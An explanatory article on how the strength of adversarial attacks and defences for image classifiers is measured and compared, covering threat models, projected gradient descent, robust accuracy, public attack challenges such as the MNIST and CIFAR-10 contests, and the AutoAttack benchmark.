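# Comparing the strength of adversarial attacks and defences across evaluation protocols and public leaderboards

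## What does it mean for one attack or defence to be stronger than another?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the standard case, an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the photograph's pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then puts it in the wrong class. An attack is a procedure for finding such changes. A defence is a way of training or modifying a model so that fewer of them work.

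Measuring the strength of an attack or a defence requires running some attack on some model, and the result depends on both. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network correctly classified 99.2% of the unaltered test digits, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. When they trained the same network on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training, its accuracy under the same attack rose to 95.6%. Other attacks on the adversarially trained network produce lower accuracy, so the 95.6% measures the defence against only one attack.

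### What the attacker may do

Comparing attacks or defences first requires an agreed threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what it may change and by how much, and what counts as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can swap in a different picture. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

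Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error grows as each pixel's value rises. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. It either sends inputs and observes the output probabilities or only the labels, sometimes with a limited number of queries, or builds examples on another model that may transfer to the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests based on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender assumes that the enemy knows the design and relies only on a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a key. Robustness to white-box attackers also implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

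A norm measures the size of a change to an image. Suppose an attacker changes two pixels by 0.03 and 0.04. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.04. The ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line length, 0.05. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the changes, 0.07, and ℓ₀ is the number of altered pixels, 2. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the threat model allows. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight of the original levels. Some budgets are too large to be meaningful. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

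Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not care about norms. They defend the convention of limiting changes by a norm because it makes robustness well defined, and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

Finally, the strength of an attack or defence depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the class the attacker chose. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, observe that papers proposing attacks tend to report results for the targeted goal, and papers proposing defences for the untargeted one. Each side reports the goal that is harder for it, since an attack that can force a chosen error can also force some error, and a model must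 resist every error to withstand untargeted attacks. As a result, a success rate from an attack paper and a robustness score from a defence paper are often measured against different goals.

### Robust accuracy, and the attack as an optimisation problem

Once the threat model is fixed, the robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. For a model f and n test images x with true labels y,

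robust accuracy(ε) = (number of images with f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ) / n.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal. Whether it and robust accuracy add up to 100% depends on how images the model got wrong before the attack are counted. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 45 under attack, giving a robust accuracy of 45%. If the 10 images it got wrong from the start count as successes, the attack success rate is 55%, and the two rates add up to 100%. If the attacker tries only the 90 correctly classified images, the success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image has to be classified correctly.

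Robust accuracy is also an average over images, although it is based on the worst change to each one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that "90% robust accuracy" at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack, and proposes searching for those inputs directly. The objection is fair for anyone who deploys a model, but the average is still the usual measure for ranking models.

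Computing the definition exactly would mean checking every permitted change to every image, which is hopeless. Random sampling doesn't rescue it: for a system that fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. So attackers turn the search into an optimisation problem. They choose a loss L, a number that grows as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and for each image they try to

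maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

Attacks optimise a loss as a proxy for the attacker's actual goal. Whether a prediction is right or wrong changes abruptly, leaving no gradient to follow, whereas the loss has a gradient almost everywhere.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual method for this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

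1. Pick a starting point, usually at random, inside the permitted region around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has left the permitted region back to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, and keep the best point found.

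As a formula, the new point is Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection and x the current point.

This example uses an invented picture with two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20), and an invented classifier with two classes. The classifier's margin in favour of the correct class is m = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.75, and its answer is correct as long as m is positive. At the start, m = 1.50 − 0.40 − 0.75 = 0.35. The attacker uses −m as the loss, with gradient (−3, +2). We set ε = 0.10, so the first pixel must stay between 0.40 and 0.60 and the second between 0.10 and 0.30. The attack uses α = 0.06 and, for simplicity, starts at the picture itself.

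The signs of the gradient are (−1, +1), so the first update gives (0.44, 0.26). Both values are within their limits, so the projection changes nothing. The margin m falls to 0.05, and the classifier is still right. The second update gives (0.38, 0.32). Both values are now outside their limits, so the projection moves them to (0.40, 0.30), where m = 1.20 − 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 and the classifier is wrong.

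If the same attack runs with α = 0.02 and three iterations, it stops at (0.44, 0.26), where m = 0.05, and the picture counts as having survived. The model and the budget are the same, and the adversarial example at (0.40, 0.30) still exists.

Each setting can produce a failure of this kind. For runs of 100 iterations, Mądry and colleagues set the step size to 2.5ε/100, so the attack can move 2.5ε in total, enough to cross the permitted region, which is 2ε wide. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is built from the model's probability for the correct class. When that probability rounds to exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The main alternative is the margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct one, as in the example above. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds more often. At ε = 8/255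 on ordinary photographs, 100 to 1,000 iterations are generally enough, though they cite a case that needed a million.

Restarting an attack from different points makes it less likely to fail because of a bad starting point. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) constructed a one-dimensional classifier with three classes in which an adversarial example exists only to the left of the image. A run that starts on the left climbs to it, but one that starts on the right climbs to the wrong edge and stays there. One run succeeds half the time, and two runs succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. In a harder version, where the uphill path to the example begins in only a small part of the region, two runs succeed 25% of the time. When computing time is short, they advise tuning the other settings on a single run and then using the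 remaining time for restarts.

### A failed attack proves nothing

If an attack finds an adversarial example, it proves that the model is not robust on that image, since anyone can check that the change fits the budget and that the model gets the image wrong. If the attack finds nothing, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one, for example because its step size was too small. The evaluation counts the image as robust either way, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

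Mądry and colleagues' results for their adversarially trained MNIST network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, have exactly this shape:

| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network was the same in every row. The final attack took 2,000 steps per image, compared with 40 for the weakest version of PGD, and gained 3.9 points.

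A drop of that size is mild. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, retested several published defences with an attack that estimates gradients from small trial changes instead of using the model's own. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a defence called PixelDefend had scored 75% at a budget of 8/255, against 47% for adversarial training. Under the new attack PixelDefend fell below 10%, while adversarial training showed no comparable drop, so PixelDefend's earlier lead had come from the choice of attack. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to 0%.

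Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true risk and its measured risk, which arises when adversarial examples exist but the chosen attack fails to find them. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where the error on held-out data is as likely to be too high as too low. An attack that misses adversarial examples always makes the model look more robust than it is. A high score may therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Eight years later, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the current standard test in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

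Some weak attacks can be detected by checking how their success rate changes with the budget. It should never fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with PGD under the ℓ₂ norm, they found no adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to alter which digit a person would read. They doubted the result, and an attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was far more brittle. But an attack can pass every such check and still be weak. Only a proof that no permitted change succeeds can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and this bound is called certified accuracy.

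### The worst result for each image

Since every success is final, successes from different attacks can be pooled. Here are three imaginary attacks on five images, all within the same threat model:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
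| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The best single attack leaves the model with 60% accuracy, but the model withstands all three attacks on only one image, so the tightest estimate of its robust accuracy is 20%. Attack C looks weak on its own but succeeds on an image where the other two fail. In general, the average of the per-image minimum is never higher than the lowest single-attack average, and the two are equal only when one attack succeeds on every image where any of the others does. The same is true of restarts, with each run counted as a separate attack.

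In practice, the gap between the strongest single attack and several attacks pooled can be small. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested dozens of published models with four attacks, which together form AutoAttack, now a standard test. Pooling counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack on it. A CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang, originally reported as 57.23% accurate under attack, scored 35.41% against the best single attack and 34.22% against all four, a difference of 119 images out of 10,000. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, pooling lowered accuracy only from 44.28% to 44.04%. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that the strongest attack alone often comes close to the pooled figure, but they still recommend pooling. It stops authors from claiming that one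 defence wins under attack X and another under attack Y, which means little when X is strong and Y is weak.

### Ranking attacks and ranking models

Attacks can be ranked by running them on the same model, with the same images and threat model. The attack that leaves the lower robust accuracy is stronger on that model, and this comparison doesn't depend on any unknown quantity because each success can be checked. The ranking may not hold on another model. In Croce and Hein's tests of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, a gradient-based attack called FAB left 44.75% robust accuracy and a black-box random search called Square Attack left 53.10%, so FAB was stronger. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

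A general ranking of attacks therefore needs several models. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) runs every attack on the same set of models with the same cap on computation, compares it on each model with the pooled best of all the attacks, and averages the results. The pooled best is only the best found so far, so a new attack can change the scores of existing ones.

Ranking models under a fixed attack looks like the mirror image, and it is harder. Write each measured score as the true robust accuracy plus a gap for the examples that the attack missed. Then for two models

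measured difference = true difference + (gap of the first − gap of the second).

Ranking two models by their accuracy under attack is reliable only when the attack overestimates their robustness by about the same amount, or by amounts that are small compared with the true difference between them. Using the same attack on both models does not ensure this. In an extreme case from Croce and Hein's tables, a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues published in 2020 scored 89.48% under a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, while Mądry and colleagues' model scored 44.75%. Under a version with a different loss and chosen target classes, they scored 0.00% and 44.28%. Both attacks were fixed, yet they ranked the models in opposite orders, each by more than 44 points. The second ranking is more credible because the attack found an adversarial example for every image against Pang and colleagues'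 model, and no model can score below zero. For such reasons, evaluators also build adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

PGD is a fixed-budget attack: it takes ε as given and tries to cause an error within it. A minimum-norm attack asks instead for the smallest change that causes an error,

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

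The C&W attacks, a well-known family of this kind named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, maximise the loss minus λ times the size of the change, and search over the weight λ to find the smallest change that still works.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, and researchers report its success rate, while a minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, and they report the mean or median. Suppose the distances for five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255, where the zero belongs to an image the model misclassified before any attack. The median is 5/255. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget, so it is 80% at zero (the clean accuracy), 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. Plotting robust accuracy against budget gives the robustness curve. A fixed-budget attack run at 8/255 would give only the 40% figure,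 and tracing the curve would require running it again at other budgets.

Measuring minimum distances still tends to overstate robustness. Scionis and colleagues note that each distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the whole measured curve lies on or above the true one. Taking the shortest distance per image over several attacks lowers the measured curve. A success rate at one budget also cannot be compared with a median distance from another paper, because an attack may have a higher success rate than another at 8/255 but a larger median distance.

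### What has to match before two scores can be compared

A robustness score depends on the whole evaluation protocol. An evaluator ranks attacks by changing the attack while keeping the rest of the protocol fixed, and ranks defences by changing the model.

| Part of the protocol | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights, pre-processing and any random components |
| Data | The same test images, and the same number of them |
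| Threat model | Knowledge, norm, budget and goal |
| Attacks | The same methods in the same implementation |
| Settings | Loss, step size, iterations, restarts and target classes |
| Computation | The number of passes through the model per image |
| Scoring rule | Pooled or single-attack results, and the treatment of images that were wrong from the start |

Small differences between evaluations are common. Croce and Hein list models tested at a perturbation limit of 8/255 (about 0.0314) separately from those tested at 0.031. They also warn that some of the published scores they list beside their own come from only part of the test set. A model with random components can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its evaluation also needs a rule for combining runs. Croce and Hein average over five runs.

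In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the confusion in comparisons of attacks to three practices: using different models and metrics, rewriting attack code without checking it against the original, and giving attacks unequal amounts of computation. Unequal computation is easy to miss because papers tend to report iterations. One iteration of PGD takes a forward pass through the network to get its output and a backward pass to get the gradient. Another attack may restart several times or tune its own settings as it runs, and so use many more passes for the same reported number of iterations.

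## What can a public attack challenge settle?

In a public challenge, everyone attacks the same network, on the same images and within the same budget, so most of the protocol matches by design. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) opened one in June 2017 with an adversarially trained network for the MNIST digits, and a second in July for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They wanted to establish how robust such networks were, and hoped that researchers proposing new defences would set up their own challenges.

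### How the MNIST challenge worked

Attackers could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They submitted a file of altered versions of all 10,000 test images, not code. The organisers ran a script that checked every image against the budget and computed the network's accuracy on the file, then sent back the accuracy and the network's answer for each image. Attackers therefore could not pick favourable images, use a different scoring rule or exceed the budget. But the rules did not limit computation or require attackers to explain how they had made their images.

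The target's weights were secret for the first few months, so contestants relied on transfer attacks, which use examples built on other networks. Mądry and colleagues published the training code, the architecture and two practice networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. They also published a hash of the secret weights file, a short fingerprint computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. Once they released the weights, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had swapped the network during the contest.

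The organisers had planned about two months for this phase, but interest grew and they extended it to 15 October 2017. Four days later they released the weights, and on 6 November they opened a new table for white-box attacks on the same network. They stopped accepting submissions on 3 May 2022.

### What lowered the MNIST score

These are selected results on the challenge network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack that changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The AutoAttack figure comes from Croce and Hein, not from the challenge's table.

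| Attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| AdvGAN, the best transfer attack | September 2017 | 92.76% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| First-order attack on a chosen target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 88.50% |
| Interval Attacks | February 2019 | 88.42% |
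| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Taking 100 small steps instead of one large one lowered accuracy by 3.84 points. Restarting the same attack 50 times lowered it by another 2.90 points, or 290 images. All the new methods of the next four years together gained 1.62 points, or 162 images, and nearly half of that gain came in the first six months. In the two years between MultiTargeted and the last leader, the record fell by 36 images. (One entry, at 88.06%, carries the date 29 February 2019, a day that never existed. The year was probably 2020, since 88.36% was enough for first place in August 2019.)

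New ideas may account for even less than 1.62 points. Gowal and colleagues tuned the optimiser, loss and step size of plain PGD. With the same 50 restarts of 100 steps, the tuned attack left accuracy at 89.03% instead of 89.62%. With 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps, it left 88.21%, which was lower than their own new attack achieved and would have led the table at the time. Careful tuning and 360 times as many steps could therefore have accounted for 1.41 of the 1.62 points using a method from 2017. The challenge's table doesn't list computation, so a reader cannot tell whether an entry moved up because of a better idea or more hardware.

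Some of the new ideas saved computation. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) describes the attack behind the 88.13% entry. The attack begins each run with a few steps that push the network's output in a random direction, which gives more varied starting points than random pixel changes do. With 1,000 restarts of 1,000 steps, it found eight more adversarial examples than Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD did with 1,800 restarts.

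The best transfer attack, AdvGAN, trains a neural network to generate the changes. It left the target network with 92.76% accuracy, almost as low as a single run of PGD with full access to the weights, but 4.76 points above the final white-box record. The comparison is a little unfair to transfer attacks, since contestants had less than four months for them and four and a half years for white-box attacks. PGD was far stronger than FGSM when the weights were available, but its extra steps made it slightly weaker when contestants built their examples on the adversarially trained practice network. In that setting, PGD left 97.79% accuracy and FGSM left 97.66%.

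### The same attack at 88.25% and 88.56%

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that never uses the model's weights. It first covers the image with vertical stripes, each as light or as dark as the budget allows. Then it repeatedly picks a square at a random position, pushes all its pixels to one end of their permitted range, and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the others shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

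In January 2020 this black-box attack took first place in a table meant for white-box attacks. Gowal and colleagues found that the network's outputs are far from linear around the test images, so a gradient measured at one point is a poor guide to the outputs a little further away, and a gradient attack needs many restarts. A random search doesn't use gradients, which helps to explain how this attack could rank first.

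Square Attack is also one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein report that it alone left this network with 88.56% accuracy, while the challenge's table gives 88.25%. The difference comes from the query budgets. For the challenge, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per run and 50 restarts, or up to a million queries per image. AutoAttack allows one run of 5,000 queries. It also shrinks the squares on a schedule that Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for 10,000 queries, so the run ends before the last two reductions in size. With up to 200 times as many queries, the attack found adversarial examples for 31 more images.

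AutoAttack's other three attacks, which use gradients, together broke only six images that Square Attack had not, bringing the pooled figure to 88.50%. That would put AutoAttack ninth in the final white-box table, behind eight entries from people who could tune their attacks to this one network for as long as they liked.

### CIFAR-10 and MultiTargeted

The CIFAR-10 challenge had the same rules, with a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues released its weights in December 2017. FGSM with its better loss function reduced the model's accuracy to 54.92%, and one run of 20-step PGD reduced it to 47.04%. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng submitted the new Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which reduced accuracy to 44.71%, apparently a 2.33-point improvement over PGD. Three days later Zheng submitted plain 20-step PGD with ten restarts, which reduced accuracy to 45.21%. Most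 of the apparent improvement came from comparing the new method with a baseline that had no restarts.

Transfer attacks fared much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The best one left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 63.39%, over 16 points higher than a single white-box run of PGD did, while the corresponding gap on MNIST was a quarter of a point. The better network for building the examples also differed. On CIFAR-10, FGSM examples left accuracy at 67.25% when built on the adversarially trained network and 85.23% when built on the normally trained one. On MNIST, PGD examples transferred slightly better from the normally trained network.

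In 2019 Gowal and colleagues took first place with MultiTargeted, which left 44.03%. Suppose the image shows a cat. Ordinary PGD with the margin loss raises whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, say "dog". If no permitted change can lift "dog" above "cat", the run climbs towards a dead end, even when a change in another direction would have made the network answer "frog". MultiTargeted assigns one wrong class t to each restart and maximises

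z_t − z_y,

where z_t and z_y are the network's raw scores for class t and for the correct class. With ten classes, nine restarts try every wrong class once. The attack is still untargeted, because an error of any kind counts as a success.

If the scores are linear functions of the pixels throughout the permitted region, each of these differences has no false peaks, so gradient steps reach its highest point from any start. Nine restarts are then certain to find an adversarial example if there is one. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee. Gowal and colleagues tried it with two restarts on random linear classifiers with three classes. It succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed, and on 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. They point out that a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is more likely to miss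 examples on the models people most want to test.

Real networks are not linear, though adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks come fairly close around the test images. In comparisons using equal computation, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 challenge network to 44.05%, while tuned PGD with the same number of steps reduced it to 44.51%. PGD was stronger on the MNIST network, which is much less linear, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. The official MultiTargeted entries, 44.03% and 88.36%, come from a version that also includes the ordinary margin loss.

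The top attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge have similar scores but use very different amounts of computation. The official MultiTargeted entry reduced the model's accuracy to 44.03% with 200,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%, a difference of one image, with about 1,900 gradient steps and at most 5,000 queries. *Diversity can be Transferred* reports 44.00% for PGD with output-diversified starts after 3,000 steps.

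### Contests with many attacks and many models

Other organisers have run contests that test many attacks against many models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran for the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up held in 2018. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) covers a 2021 contest on ARES, a platform for testing robustness.

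| Contest | What attacks could use | What the organisers fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Neither weights nor queries | 5,000 secret images; ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255; 500 seconds per 100 images | Attacks: average error rate caused. Defences: average accuracy |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | The model's decisions, for up to 1,000 queries per image | 500 secret images in the final; time limits for attacks and models | Median ℓ₂ size of the changes found |
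| ARES, 2021 | Gradients and raw class scores | 15 known models, then 15 secret ones; ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255; on average under 100 backward and 200 forward passes per image | Average error rate over the models |

At NIPS 2017 the organisers ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks against 107 defences. The winning defence, from the team TSAIL, used a neural network to remove adversarial noise before classifying the image. It classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average across all attacks, but only 11.8% under the attack that was most effective against it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th with an average of 87.2%.

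The many weak attacks raise a defence's average score, and more weak entries would have raised it further. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so the 11.8% is more informative than the average. Even that figure favours TSAIL's defence, because Kurakin and colleagues took the single attack that was most effective over the whole set of images. Taking the most effective attack for each image could have lowered the figure but not raised it. Kurakin and colleagues also warn that attackers who know about this kind of denoising defence have defeated it in white-box tests.

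TSAIL also won both attack tracks, with an iterative attack that keeps a running average of past gradients. The team argued that taking many greedy steps overfits the adversarial examples to the network used to build them, so they transfer poorly to other networks, and that averaging the gradients reduces this overfitting. Overfitting would also explain why PGD did worse than FGSM in the MNIST transfer table.

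In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, attacks could query each model and adapt to it, and teams could keep improving their entries for three and a half months. Each new submission was tested against the five best opponents at the time, and the organisers updated those groups of five in two interim rounds. A model's score was the median, over the images, of the smallest change that any of the five attacks had found. The contest therefore used the worst case for each image, whereas NIPS 2017 had used an average. The scoring was circular, as Brendel and colleagues acknowledge, because the choice of the best attacks depended on the best models and the reverse. For the final ranking, they started from all pairings of attacks and models and eliminated the weaker half in successive rounds. They estimated that a full tournament between 100 attacks and 100 models would have taken up to 925 days on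 one graphics processor, and that the elimination rounds reduced this to 82 days.

The winning defences withstood query attacks much better than the organisers' baselines. When Brendel and colleagues later tested them with white-box attacks, only a small part of the improvement remained. The contest had mostly rewarded resistance to attackers limited to 1,000 queries. Within the same limit, the winning attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to the strength of white-box attacks. The team that won the untargeted track started from adversarial examples built on its own networks, and found that adversarially trained networks gave better directions, as in the CIFAR-10 challenge.

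The ARES contest is the closest to Mądry and colleagues' white-box tables, but its rules address two of the tables' weaknesses. The rules capped computation, and teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on 15 models that the teams had not seen. An attack could use those models' gradients while it ran, but teams could not spend months tuning it to the models by hand. More than 1,600 teams took part, and the top six had final scores between 50.887% and 51.104%, measured as the average error rate over the 15 models.

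One of those teams, S3L, suggested that the results were so close because few images could decide the contest. In its tests on adversarially trained models, about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, which left roughly 10% to separate the teams. Teams therefore put much of their ingenuity into dividing up the permitted passes. The winning team, "green hand", stopped attacking images on which the loss stayed low and used the passes on others. The runner-up, UM-SIAT, ran a short test on each model and, if the model looked weak, switched to attacking the nine wrong classes separately.

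Green hand led in all three stages, on both the known and the secret models, which is better evidence of a generally strong attack than first place on a single network. The order behind it was less stable. S3L moved from fifth to third among the six between the second stage and the final, where the models stayed the same but the number of images per dataset rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Dong and colleagues admitted only adversarially trained models, because these have usable gradients and no random components, so the contest did not test attacks against other kinds of defence.

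### From one network to others

The MNIST challenge showed that its network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is at most 88.00%, which anyone with the winning file can check. The true figure may be lower, since each entry is a single file and the table does not combine entries. Three attacks by Gowal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 88.21%, 88.36% and 88.43% separately, and to 88.18% when combined.

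The model's true robust accuracy is probably not much lower than the record, the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. The record had almost stopped falling by 2021, and very different methods, such as Square Attack's random search and PGD with thousands of restarts, gave results within a few dozen images of each other. If the gradient attacks were all missing the same large group of adversarial examples, a search without gradients should have found some of them. This argument doesn't amount to a proof, because it relies on attacks having failed.

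The challenge is a much weaker guide to which attack to use on another network. Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four components on the MNIST network and the weakest on the CIFAR-10 one. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested the MNIST challenge's defence with changes that have a small ℓ₁ norm, and in several of its experiments the most altered pixel moved by more than 0.8. Such images break the challenge's limit on each pixel, so the white-box table doesn't show how well the network resists them.

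Even when a public challenge has drawn strong attacks, the resulting score is not comparable with one that another network's developers measured themselves. Croce and Hein list an MNIST model by Jang and colleagues with a published robust accuracy of 94.61%, five points above the 89.62% they list for the challenge network. Under AutoAttack, Jang and colleagues' model fell to 87.99% and the challenge network to 88.50%. The challenge network had seemed weaker largely because its published figure came from a stronger attack.

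## How does one standard attack make defences comparable?

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that anyone could run it on any image classifier. Carlini and colleagues had already published guidelines for testing defences, but papers that tried to follow them could still overstate robustness. Croce and Hein attributed this to the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. AutoAttack avoids this by running its four attacks with preset values. Jang and colleagues' MNIST model lost its apparent lead over the challenge network once both were tested with AutoAttack.

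Croce and Hein combined attacks that fail for different reasons, so that a model that withstands one will probably fall to another. This keeps the overestimates of different models' robustness closer together, which a fair ranking requires.

### Auto-PGD and its step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps explore the permitted region quickly but overshoot the peaks of the loss, while small steps increase the loss steadily but explore little. The loss in ordinary PGD also tends to stop increasing after a few iterations, so the number of iterations a paper reports is a poor guide to attack strength.

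Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε.
2. Take a gradient step as in PGD, then blend it with the previous move.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. After halving it, return to the best point and continue from there.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the blending in step 2 works as follows, where Π is again the projection onto the permitted region:

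z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇L))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

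- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Suppose ε is 8/255, so η starts at 16/255, and 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. That is less than 75% of 22 (16.5), so the attack halves η to 8/255 and goes back to its best point. If 16 of the next 19 steps raise the loss, η stays the same. Now suppose the loss starts to cycle, rising for three steps and dropping back on the fourth. By iteration 57, 12 of the last 16 steps have raised the loss, which is exactly 75%, so the first condition doesn't apply. But the best loss has not improved, so the second condition halves η to 4/255.

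Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions used three fixed step sizes, each with and without the blending step. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the other models, a fixed step of 2ε worked best, probably because their gradients were misleading and such large steps amounted to a random search.

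Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than the best single version of PGD, leaving an average accuracy of 54.00% over the 43 models compared with 54.84%. Replacing its cross-entropy loss with a new one lowered the average by a further 5.47 points, to 48.53%.

### The DLR loss

A classifier gives each class a raw score and predicts the class with the highest. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change its predictions, but it can disable an attack that uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For example, if a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for frog and −1 for ship, the probability of "cat" is about 86%. Multiplying the scores by ten brings that probability within about two billionths of 1, which rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The gradient is then zero, although the classifier is no harder to fool.

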